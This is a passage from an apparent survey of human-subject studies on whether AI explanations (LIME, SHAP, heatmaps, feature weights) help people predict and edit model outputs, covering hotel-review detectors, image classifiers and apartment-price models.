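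Each additional point of technical literacy was associated with a 0.6-point higher self-rating of understanding, but with no clear change in the number of correct answers.

### Editing hotel reviews

Arora and colleagues built two detectors that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a linear model, which gives every word its own weight. The other was based on BERT, a neural network language model in which a word's effect depends on the words around it. The linear detector correctly classified about 87.8% of reviews and the BERT detector about 89.8%, while people in earlier research were correct about 60% of the time. Arora and colleagues chose the task partly because people have few firm beliefs about what a fake review looks like, so their own opinions are less likely to interfere when they predict the detector's output.

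Participants, also from Mechanical Turk, worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each training review, they first guessed the detector's output. They then saw the output, the detector's confidence in it and, in most groups, an explanation that highlighted words in the review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the detector's confidence or change its output. The output, confidence and highlights updated as they typed.

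One review began by warning readers not to stay at the hotel and continued, "My family and I stayed here for a weekend trip." The detector classified it as fake, and the highlights linked "My" and "family" to that output. In the example Arora and colleagues published, changing "looked nice" to "were nice" lowered the detector's confidence by only 1.3 percentage points, to 96.8%.

Participants were not allowed to change what the review said about the guest's stay. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not invent a complaint about rude staff. Without this rule, a participant could have replaced the review with a different one and learned nothing about the original.

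Participants saw a test review after every two training reviews, which reduced the memory problem that Hase and Bansal's forward test had. The highlights disappeared during test reviews, but participants could still see how their edits affected the detector's confidence.

### Seven groups

Each of the seven groups had about 25 people. Two were control groups, one for each detector, whose members edited reviews with live feedback but never saw an explanation. A third group saw the linear detector's own word weights.

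The other four groups worked with BERT. One saw LIME highlights, and another saw integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is a feature attribution method that moves step by step from a neutral starting point to the actual review and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way.

The last two groups saw word weights from a linear model that imitated BERT. Arora and colleagues collected 13,700 more hotel reviews and trained the linear model to reproduce BERT's outputs on them. It matched BERT's output on 88.2% of these reviews. Both groups saw the weights as highlights, and one group also saw lists of the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake".

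| Detector and explanation | Simulation accuracy | Confidence reduction in training, points | Confidence reduction in test, points | Outputs changed in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear, its own word weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
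| BERT, imitating model's weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, imitating model's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

### Predicting the detector

No explanation significantly improved simulation accuracy for either detector. After adjusting for differences between the sets of reviews, Arora and colleagues estimated that the linear detector's own weights improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to +6.7). The estimate for LIME was zero (−5.5 to +5.4). The largest estimate was 3.4 points, for the imitating model's weights (−2.0 to +8.8). Large benefits are therefore unlikely, but a benefit of several points is possible for some methods.

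These figures combine the training and test reviews, because in both, participants guessed the detector's output before seeing the explanation. They therefore include guesses from the start of the session, when participants had seen few or no explanations. If participants improved during the session, the combined figures would understate how well they could predict the detector by the end.

Even the control groups learned surprisingly little. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, which Arora and colleagues put at about 225 different inputs over the session. Someone who simply gave her own opinion of each review, with the usual human accuracy of 60%, would agree with the linear detector about 58% of the time if her mistakes were unrelated to the detector's:

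0.60 × 0.878 + 0.40 × 0.122 ≈ 0.58

The participants who actually worked with the linear detector, with or without explanations, scored no higher than that.

### Lowering the detector's confidence

The editing scores varied much more. During training, the linear detector's weights helped people reduce its confidence by 21.3 points, compared with 8.0 in the control group. This is unsurprising, since the highlights showed them which words to change. In the test, without highlights, the difference shrank to about 3 points. Arora and colleagues described it as significant at the 0.05 level, but in their table it is significant only at the 0.1 level, with an interval from −0.2 to +6.0.

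Participants did best after training with both the imitating model's weights and its word lists. In the test, they reduced BERT's confidence by 23.6 points and changed its output on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 9.2 points and 12.4% for participants without explanations. Both differences are clear. The weights without the lists gave smaller gains, significant only at the 0.1 level.

Participants seem to have used the lists. About a fifth of their edits in the test involved a listed word, though the lists were no longer on the screen. Some may have written the words down, since they worked online and unsupervised, but they would still have had to fit the words in without changing the guest's account.

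LIME highlights did not help, even though participants paid attention to them. In 67.2% of cases, the first word participants replaced was among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words in the review, compared with about 20% if they had chosen at random. These edits reduced BERT's confidence less than edits guided by integrated gradients or the imitating model. A likely reason LIME did not help in the test is that its weights apply to only one review, whereas the imitating model gives a word the same weight in every review, so people can reuse what they learn.

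### Knowing which edits work without knowing the output

The group with the word lists was the best at editing, but its simulation accuracy, 55.7%, was slightly below that of the BERT control group. A simplified linear detector shows how this can happen. Suppose it adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a probability:

probability of "fake" = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A participant who knows only that "my" has a weight of +0.3 and "family" +0.2 can't predict the detector's output, because it also depends on the other words in the review. If the weights of those words add up to −0.1, the total is +0.4, the probability that the review is fake is 60%, and the detector outputs "fake". If they add up to −0.9, the total is −0.4, the probability is 40%, and the output is "genuine".

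Those two weights are enough for her to choose a good edit, even though she can't tell from them what probability of "fake" the detector started with. Deleting both words lowers the probability from 60% to 48% in one case and from 40% to 29% in the other.

Arora and colleagues recommended editing tests because people may learn a few real facts about a model long before they can combine them into a prediction, and a test that scores only predictions of the final output won't detect this. Editing performance also differed between explanation methods, whereas simulation accuracy did not. However, someone can become good at editing by learning a few tricks. A person deciding when to overrule a detector needs to know what it will output for the review in front of her, and a list of words that fool it may not help much. Live feedback also helps people succeed through quick trial and error, but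 the control groups had it too, so it can't explain the differences between groups.

### Why only one experiment found a gain

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. Cheng and colleagues found their largest gains by comparing people who could change the input with people who couldn't. Arora and colleagues let everyone, including the control groups, change the input, and varied the explanation. The closest comparison in the admissions experiment is between its two interactive pages, where people scored 7.5 when the workings were shown and 6.9 when they weren't. That difference of about 5 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance. Neither study clearly shows that explanations helped people predict the output of a model they could already experiment with.

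Experimenting probably worked better on the admissions algorithm because it has fewer features. As in Hase and Bansal's income data, every case has the same few features. With 225 attempts, a participant could test each of the 15 attributes 15 times, but could not test every word in a review detector's vocabulary. Arora and colleagues mention an earlier study of linear property-price models in which people could predict the output of a model with two features but not of one with eight.

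BERT is far larger than the admissions algorithm, and a word's effect on its output can change with the context. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because people also failed to predict the linear detector, which uses the same kind of weighted sum as the admissions algorithm.

The questions also differed. Arora and colleagues scored every guess on whether it matched the detector's output. At least seven of Cheng and colleagues' 12 questions could be answered from the direction or relative size of one or two weights, which is closer to what the editing test measures. The published scores combine all 12 questions, so they don't show how much, if at all, people got better at predicting decisions. Sensible assumptions about grades and test scores would also have helped with the admissions questions, but few people have useful assumptions about the vocabulary of fake reviews.

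Arora and colleagues did not measure computing background, so their results can't show whether programmers would have learned more from the same edits.

### Later experiments with interactive explanations

Mindlin and colleagues had participants learn about a model that classifies incomes, then predict its outputs when they could not look up answers or explanations. While learning, some read a report containing every explanation, and others chose questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window. Those who chose questions did better in the final test (p = 0.004), but rated their understanding no higher. They could not type in their own inputs, but one listed question let them check what would happen if a single attribute changed. The people who improved most had used this question more often than those who improved least, yet both groups rated its answers the least useful.

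Only 107 of the 200 participants remained in this analysis. Mindlin and colleagues excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with an attribute they had been shown was irrelevant. This rule removes people who misunderstood the model as well as those who were inattentive. If one of the interfaces caused more misunderstandings, the exclusions would distort the comparison.

Being able to intervene doesn't always help, even for experts. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), 18 machine learning experts judged whether an image classifier was right, which is a different task from predicting its output. Their accuracy was 72.7% with static explanations and 73.6% when they could redirect the classifier's attention and see its new output.

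Changing the input can also confuse people. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 participants a mock-up of a bird classifier. Participants could alter six parts of a bird, giving 64 possible images, and watch the output and explanation change. In 61 of 72 trials, they changed one part at a time and restored it before trying another. Six participants used the edits to correct a misunderstanding of the static explanation, but 12 found the edits confusing. Those 12 included five of the six participants who had little experience of either machine learning or birds. This suggests that novices may need more help with interactive explanations, but the study did not measure how well anyone could predict the classifier, and it had too few participants to show whether inexperience with machine learning or with birds was responsible.

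## Heatmaps on images and curves

In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the highlights marked words, so participants could at least see which words affected the detector. A heatmap on a photograph marks patches of pixels, and the viewer has to work out which feature of a patch mattered. In one large experiment, heatmaps helped people predict the outputs of a model that relied on snow in the background, but not those of a model that had to tell two kinds of fox apart.

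### What a heatmap leaves out

Occlusion, one of the simplest ways to make a heatmap, covers one square of the image at a time and records how much the model's score falls. For example, a model might give a photograph a score of 0.90 for "kit fox". If covering the ears lowers the score to 0.50, the ears get a value of 0.40 and a strong colour. If covering a patch of grass lowers it to 0.88, the grass gets 0.02 and almost no colour.

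This heatmap shows the viewer that the ears mattered, but not whether the model responded to their size, shape or colour. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as showing "where" to look but not "what" to look at. To predict the output for the next photograph, the viewer needs a rule such as "large ears mean 'kit fox'", and the heatmap provides only the "ears" part.

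Some methods also don't show whether a region counted for or against the output. Saliency shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, but not in which direction. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's last layers, keeps only the regions that raised the score, so its heatmap leaves out anything that counted against the output.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) give an example in which knowing which part of an image influenced a network explains very little. The network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap did not show why. Their method finds visual patterns that recur across many training images and shows typical examples of each pattern next to its location. For the astronaut, the two most influential patterns were dirt and ski pants. People clearing snow with a shovel often wear ski pants,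 and the network had apparently treated the spacesuit as ski pants.

People may not notice when a heatmap fails to show them what matters to a model. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports a test in which 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image model. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

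### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk for three prediction tasks, each with its own image model. They excluded people who failed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions or an attention check, which left 723, about 240 per task.

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method, and one group saw none. The eighth saw heatmaps that marked whatever stood out in the photograph, regardless of the model. Colin and colleagues included these unrelated heatmaps to check whether people do better simply because a coloured image holds their attention.

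Participants studied five photographs with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. They did this three times, for a total of 15 training photographs and 21 predictions. The heatmaps appeared only on training photographs, so they couldn't reveal the answers. During each test, participants could look back at the five photographs they had just studied, and each person was in only one group. These choices reduced the memory and practice problems in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

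In the wolf task, the model classified animals as huskies or wolves by their background, such as snow or grass. Half of the outputs that participants saw were wrong, which guards against participants scoring well just by naming the true animal.

The leaf task used two plant families, Betulaceae (the birch family) and Celastraceae (which includes spindle trees). Overall shape doesn't separate their leaves, and the model seemed to rely on fine details such as veins and edges. Colin and colleagues did not balance the numbers of right and wrong model outputs here because they expected few participants to know the plants.

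The fox task used a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model confused kit foxes with red foxes so often that Colin and colleagues could again choose examples so that it was wrong on half of them.

The table gives average simulation accuracy over the three tests. Bold marks a statistically significant gain over seeing no heatmap.

| Heatmap | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
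|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | **83.4%** | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0%** | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | **74.9%** | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5%** | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM improved scores in the wolf task by 21 percentage points, a very large benefit. Most of it appeared after only five training photographs, when the Grad-CAM group scored 77.6% and people without heatmaps scored 55.7%. A viewer who sees colour on the snow instead of the animal can easily guess that the model relies on snow, because people recognise snow from one photograph to the next.

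The best method depended on the task. Saliency barely helped with wolves but was among the best methods for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that Saliency's heatmaps, which consist of many small specks, suit fine details such as veins but make a broad background look like noise. Grad-CAM's large blobs suit broad backgrounds better than fine details. SmoothGrad, which averages Saliency over many slightly altered copies of the image, was the only method with a significant benefit in both tasks.

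None of the methods helped with foxes. Five of the six groups with real heatmaps scored below the group without them, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

People shown the unrelated heatmaps scored 3 to 4 points lower than people shown none in the wolf and fox tasks, but 1.5 points higher in the leaf task. Colin and colleagues also concluded from the drops that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but they reported no test showing that either drop was more than chance.

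### Three possible reasons for the failure on foxes

A heatmap might mislead people by marking pixels that the model didn't use. Researchers usually check for this with automated tests. The deletion test, for example, removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the model's score drops. A fast drop gives the heatmap a high score for faithfulness, also called correctness, which is how well it reflects what drove the output.

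Colin and colleagues compared these scores with how much each method helped people. The fox heatmaps were no less faithful than the others. In the wolf and leaf tasks, some of the methods that helped people least had some of the highest faithfulness scores. Two other computer tests of faithfulness did not predict human performance any better.

Heatmaps might also fail to help because they are too complex for people to take in. Colin and colleagues estimated each heatmap's complexity from how well it compresses as a JPEG. Simpler heatmaps helped more in the wolf task, but the fox heatmaps were not unusually complex.

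They found the best match with similarity. They cut out the regions that each method marked as most important for the two classes and measured how alike they looked, using a program that approximates human judgements. The scores ran from 0.24 to 0.31 for wolves and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. This fits the argument about "where" and "what". If a heatmap marks the ears of both foxes and the ears look nearly the same, the viewer can't tell which kind of ear leads to which output.

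Colin and colleagues suggested that heatmaps may stop helping once similarity passes a certain threshold, but one of their results doesn't fit. Integrated gradients significantly improved accuracy on leaves, even though its similarity score there, 0.411, was slightly higher than any method's score on foxes. Similarity may still matter, but the evidence comes mainly from differences between three tasks that also used different models and subjects. Alternatively, the model's way of separating foxes may be too complicated to learn from 15 photographs, whatever the explanation shows. People without heatmaps scored 58.8% in both the first and the last fox test, so they learned nothing measurable from the extra examples.

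Fel and colleagues showed people the recurring patterns that CRAFT finds, to supply the "what" that heatmaps leave out. They reported a significant improvement on two of the same three tasks, which suggests that part of the problem is what heatmaps show and not the people reading them.

### Answers to questions about photographs

In an earlier experiment, people learned to predict an image model's behavior, but heatmaps did not help them. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a model that answers questions such as "What color is the umbrella?" about photographs. Each of 280 Mechanical Turk workers saw one question paired with 100 photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Some predicted the model's exact answer, and others predicted whether it would be right.

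Workers who were shown the model's answer after each training prediction correctly predicted 51.1% of its answers in the test, compared with 21.3% for workers without this feedback. Always guessing the model's most common answer to the question would have been right 31.4% of the time. Feedback also raised accuracy by 13 points among workers predicting whether the model would be right. The workers had noticed the model's habits, such as usually answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed.

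Adding heatmaps or a chart of the model's confidence did not significantly improve performance on either task. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed these explanations throughout, only during training, or, for people who had received no feedback, only in the test. In a footnote, they say they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations when they tried the tasks themselves, even though they knew how the model worked.

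Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps on images and found that heatmaps sometimes improve people's performance, but often make no difference or even reduce it. They helped more often when people had to judge the model, for instance by predicting its outputs, than when people had to classify the image themselves. Müller found only limited evidence on whether the viewer's expertise matters.

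### Users with machine learning experience

Colin and colleagues did not measure how much their participants knew about machine learning, and acknowledged that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. Perhaps heatmaps help only people who know how image models tend to fail. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested 43 people with some experience of machine learning in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, and discarded the answers of one who misunderstood the directions.

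In the counterfactual task, a model had to detect a bus or train in a photograph. Participants saw the photograph, the model's output, and a copy of the photograph with a randomly placed rectangle blurred. The rectangle was 60% of the image's width and height. Participants predicted whether the blur would change the output. They studied 32 examples before answering 12 questions.

The other task, model selection, used two models. Im and colleagues had trained one on wrongly labelled photographs, so that it learned to detect cars, vans and trucks instead of buses and trains. Participants studied 32 examples and then chose which model was more likely to classify each of 12 new photographs correctly. They also answered three questions about which model a company should use.

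Some participants saw heatmaps only in training, and others also saw them while answering. Im and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and an artificial "oracle" heatmap, which they made from simple rules designed to reveal the answer. In the model selection task, the difference between the two models' oracle heatmaps always indicated the right choice. In the counterfactual task, the oracle marked a vehicle if the model had detected a bus or train. Otherwise it marked random pixels, which were meant to convey that no blur would change the output. Im and colleagues reasoned that if people couldn't use the oracle, real heatmaps were unlikely to do better.

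| Heatmap | When participants saw it | Counterfactual simulation | Model selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.9% ± 11.5 | 67.8% ± 9.7 |
| SmoothGrad | Training | 65.3% ± 12.3 | 80.0% ± 9.1 |
| Grad-CAM | Training | 63.1% ± 10.4 | 68.6% ± 8.9 |
| Oracle | Training | 54.2% ± 11.6 | 72.2% ± 9.3 |
| SmoothGrad | Training and test | 63.3% ± 11.2 | 48.9% ± 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM | Training and test | 58.3% ± 11.5 | 66.7% ± 9.8 |
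| Oracle | Training and test | 68.1% ± 10.8 | 75.6% ± 8.9 |

None of the heatmaps, including the oracle, significantly improved accuracy in either task. In the comparison closest to significance, accuracy was 19 points lower when people could see SmoothGrad while choosing between the models than when they had no heatmaps (p = 0.010, against a corrected threshold of 0.0083).

So there is no good evidence that heatmaps helped this trained group, but the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It split 42 people into seven groups of about six. Im and colleagues wrote that the sample was too small to detect very small improvements, but it was also too small to detect fairly large ones. For the oracle in the counterfactual test, the published margins imply an effect anywhere from about −5 to +27 points. This range is probably too narrow, because the margins match a calculation that treats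 every answer as independent, although each person gave 12.

Participants' comments suggest that heatmaps can make patterns in a model's output harder to notice. When the model had not detected a bus or train, blurring did not change its output. In the group without heatmaps, 83% mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Some Grad-CAM users instead proposed elaborate theories, such as that the model looks for streaks of similar colour.

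But noticing the pattern did not lead to good predictions. About half of the questions used photographs with no bus or train. If the model classified most of those correctly, someone who always answered "no change" on those and guessed on the rest would have scored about 75%. The group without heatmaps scored 57%. Perhaps people put the pattern into words only when Im and colleagues asked them to describe the model at the end.

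Im and colleagues did not test people without machine learning experience, but their results suggest that having some is not enough to make heatmaps reliably useful.

### How correct does a heatmap have to be?

In Colin and colleagues' comparison with faithfulness scores, the six methods also differed in how coarse, noisy and intricate their heatmaps looked. Any of these differences could have hidden an effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by changing only how correct the heatmap was.

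Baer and colleagues used curves instead of photographs so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about animals or objects. Each curve had 200 points and wandered up and down at random. At a random place, the researchers added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, 30 points wide. The random ups and downs were about as large as the added feature, so it was hard to find without help. The researchers told participants that an AI had classified the curves, but there was no real model, and the supposed output always matched the added feature.

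The researchers knew exactly which points determined the output, so they could control how correct the heatmap was. At 100%, the coloured region covered the whole peak or valley. For the other groups, they slid the region sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley and some of the curve next to it. At 70%, for example, the heatmap was off by 9 of the curve's 200 points. The colours looked the same in every group.

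Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and randomly assigned them to the four levels. Participants predicted the output for 20 curves with feedback, then for 20 more without it. The heatmap stayed visible during the test, but it couldn't reveal the answer because it marked peaks and valleys the same way.

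| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Simulation accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy depended on correctness. It was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness than at 100% (95% interval from 7.0 to 22.2 points lower), and 8.1 points lower than at 85%. Accuracy was also 6.6 points lower at 85% than at 100%, but that difference was inconclusive (interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher).

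Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpreted this as a threshold, between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. However, people at 70% were already only 4 points above guessing, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. The two steps from 100% to 70% caused similar losses, which also fits a steady decline to chance.

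A computed correctness score is therefore a poor guide to how well people will understand a model. A large loss of correctness can make a heatmap nearly useless, but Baer and colleagues could not establish whether a 15-point difference near the top of the scale matters, and they think real methods could plausibly differ by that much. Their measure was also simpler than those in common use because it compared the heatmap with a known region. With a real model, nobody knows the true region, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests such as deletion.

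Even with heatmaps that were 100% correct, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, and most of the others scored much closer to chance. The heatmap showed them exactly where to look, but they had to discover for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. This is the same gap between "where" and "what" that Colin and colleagues described, though the rule here was far simpler.

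When the coloured region was off-centre, it covered part of the curve that had nothing to do with the output, so a participant could reasonably conclude that the AI was responding to a slope or trend. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the heatmap, for instance writing that the AI focused on the "hot areas".

Some people predicted well without being able to state the rule. Of the 23 high scorers in the 100% group, 12 described it correctly, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to associate shapes with classes without putting this into words, since abstract curves are hard to describe.

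People with poor heatmaps often didn't realise how little they had learned. The 70% group could barely predict the AI, yet 40% of them agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% of the 100% group. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlation was mostly near zero at the other levels.

Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment measured how much people's accuracy depends on the heatmap's correctness, not how much seeing a heatmap helps. If people without a heatmap would have scored about 50%, a fully correct one added about 19 points. That baseline is plausible given how well the random curve hid the feature, but Baer and colleagues did not test it. They also can't tell whether people whose heatmaps were 55% or 70% correct got nothing from them or followed them to the wrong part of the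 curve.

Baer and colleagues asked participants whether they had a technical background. The counts for the four groups add up to 66 who said yes and 134 who said no, but the paper's total row reverses these numbers. The researchers did not report whether the technical participants were more likely to be among the high scorers, but they published the anonymised data, so others could check.

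## Feature weights and rules for tabular models

A heatmap can show that a fox's ears mattered without showing what about them mattered. Tabular data avoids much of this problem because it records the same named facts about every case. A reader who learns that each bathroom adds $350,000 to a predicted price knows which feature counts and what it does. But when researchers gave lay participants such numbers, only sets of two helped them predict the model's output. Seeing the numbers also made people less likely to correct an absurd price.

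### Two weights or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, and published a revised account in 2021. Participants worked with a linear model that predicts the selling price of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. The simpler version of the model uses two features:

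price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One test apartment had one bathroom and 925 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for the bathroom and $925,000 for the floor area, then subtracts $260,000. The result is $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. Anyone who can see the two weights can do this calculation in a few seconds, and the same method works for every other apartment.

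The other version uses eight features. It keeps the weights for bathrooms and floor area and the $260,000 deduction, and adds weights for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. For the same apartment, the six extra features lower the price to $957,560, which also rounds to $1.0 million. The researchers chose the ordinary apartments so that both versions always gave the same rounded price. For these apartments, participants who saw eight weights could have ignored the extra six and still got the right answer, but they had no way of knowing this.

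In the first experiment, 998 people saw one of the two versions, with its weights either visible or hidden. Another 252 had no model. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment, and the groups with hidden weights could see which of those facts the model used. People with a model first studied ten apartments, each shown with the model's price and the actual price. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed the model's price, saw what it was, and estimated what the apartment had sold for. People with visible weights could still see them while guessing.

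Because the model outputs a price rather than a category, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured simulation error, the average distance between a participant's guess and the model's price. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere.

| Features | Weights | Participants, first experiment | Simulation error, first experiment | Simulation error, second experiment |
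|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Visible | 248 | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Two | Hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight | Visible | 247 | $261,000 | $26,000 |
| Eight | Hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $22,000 |

Seeing the weights reduced the error by $74,000, or more than a third, when the model had two features, but increased it by $22,000 when the model had eight. The researchers had predicted that people would do best with two visible weights, but noticed the poor results with eight only afterwards. The gap between the two eight-feature groups is about twice its standard error in the first experiment, judging by the published test statistics, and nearly three times in the second. The gap is probably real, though much less certain than the benefit of two visible weights.

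People who couldn't see the weights still learned a good deal from the ten examples. Someone who answered $1.2 million for every ordinary apartment would have been off by about $390,000 on average, far more than any group. Someone who calculated every price with the formula would have been off by at most $27,000, because of rounding. The best group's error of $132,000 suggests that many people estimated the price without calculating it, even though they could see the formula.

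This helps explain why Cheng and colleagues found only a small gain from showing people how an admissions algorithm with 15 attributes works. Although a linear model is easy to describe, it is hard to add up 15 products in your head.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues selected participants only by country and approval ratings on earlier tasks, and did not compare people with different amounts of computing background. They acknowledged that data scientists might respond differently. The arithmetic takes no technical training, but a programmer might be more willing to do it, or quicker to see that most of the price comes from two of the eight features.

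### Accepting an absurd price

The last two test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The researchers made up the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicted $1,516,000 for it, because the model adds $1,050,000 for three bathrooms regardless of the apartment's size.

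Visible weights made people worse at noticing such mistakes. The researchers had expected them to help, since anyone who sees $350,000 per bathroom can work out what went wrong. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a model with two features gave an average estimate of $1.48 million when the weights were visible, almost exactly the model's price, and $1.36 million when they were hidden. With eight features, the averages were $1.38 million with visible weights and $1.25 million with hidden ones. The effect of visible weights was statistically significant (p = 0.003) and appeared again in the second experiment. The apartment did not exist, so it had no true price, but few buyers would pay extra for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment of that size.

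Results were less consistent for the apartment that had actually been sold. In both experiments, people with visible weights estimated its price less accurately than people with hidden weights, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's price. People with no model made the most accurate estimates.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons for the effect. The first is anchoring. People could see their earlier guess of the model's price when they gave their own estimate, and it may have pulled their estimate towards it. Those who had predicted the model well saw a guess that was far too high. Those with hidden weights had wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so their guess was lower and more sensible. The second is information overload, since people busy with weights and sums may not have noticed the layout.

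In the third experiment, about 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw any model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The fourth experiment tested overload more directly. Its 800 participants all used the two-feature model and did not have to guess its output, so no such guess could anchor them. Half saw a message in red saying that the apartment's combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People with visible weights again stayed closer to the model's excessive prices when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when there was one. This fits the overload explanation, although the message may also have worked simply by making everyone distrust the price.

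For ordinary apartments, seeing the model's weights made no practical difference to people's own price estimates. In the first experiment, people were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average with a model and by $331,000 without one. The model itself was off by about $180,000, so people would have done better to copy it, but seeing its two weights did not make them follow it more closely.

The group that best predicted the model's output was therefore also the most likely to accept its worst price estimate. Knowing what a model will output helps people overrule it only if they also check whether the output makes sense.

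There is also some evidence that people can remember a short formula after it is off the screen. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to price each apartment before seeing the model for that apartment. Participants who had seen the two weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's price than other participants did. They had apparently learned roughly how much a bathroom adds to the model's price and were applying it themselves. The researchers had to redesign the experiment as a result.

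### When a feature has no fixed weight

In a linear model, an extra bathroom adds the same amount to the predicted price of every apartment. In a neural network, a second bathroom can raise the predicted price of a large apartment but add nothing to that of a studio, so no single number describes its effect. LIME and SHAP therefore calculate new numbers for each apartment. This makes it harder for people to predict the model's output, because the numbers for one apartment may be wrong for the next.

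Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested LIME and SHAP on 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. The participants had backgrounds in computer science, mathematics and physics, but only 12 had used such explanation tools before. The model was a neural network that sorted Boston housing records into low, medium and high prices using five features. In a trial run, people had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. They assigned 24 people to LIME and 22 to SHAP.

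The first task tested whether people could apply explanations to new apartments. They read explanations for three apartments that the model had classified as low-price, then answered questions about two others, such as how the value of F1 affects the probability of a low price. The model classified one of the new apartments with high confidence, while the other was closer to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

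Right answers earned two points and wrong answers lost one. With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.18 on the confident case to 5.55 on the case near the boundary. With LIME, it rose from 5.42 to 6.0, but the change was not significant. A drop near the boundary makes sense, because features there push the output in opposite directions with similar strength, and small misreadings matter more. But each score comes from a single apartment, so something else about the two apartments could have caused the difference.

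People were poor judges of their own performance. The researchers asked 20 of them which of the two cases was harder, and 15 chose the one where the model was confident, often because they had still been getting used to the charts. None of those 15 correctly answered the questions about the other case, which they had considered easier.

In the second task, participants saw one explained apartment from each price class and predicted the model's output for two new ones. The model had misclassified both, so anyone who gave the true price class would be wrong. People who saw LIME explanations correctly predicted 20 of 48 outputs (42%), and people who saw SHAP explanations predicted 15 of 44 (34%). Picking one of the three classes at random would give 33%. Many SHAP users worked out the apartment's true class but didn't anticipate the model's mistake.

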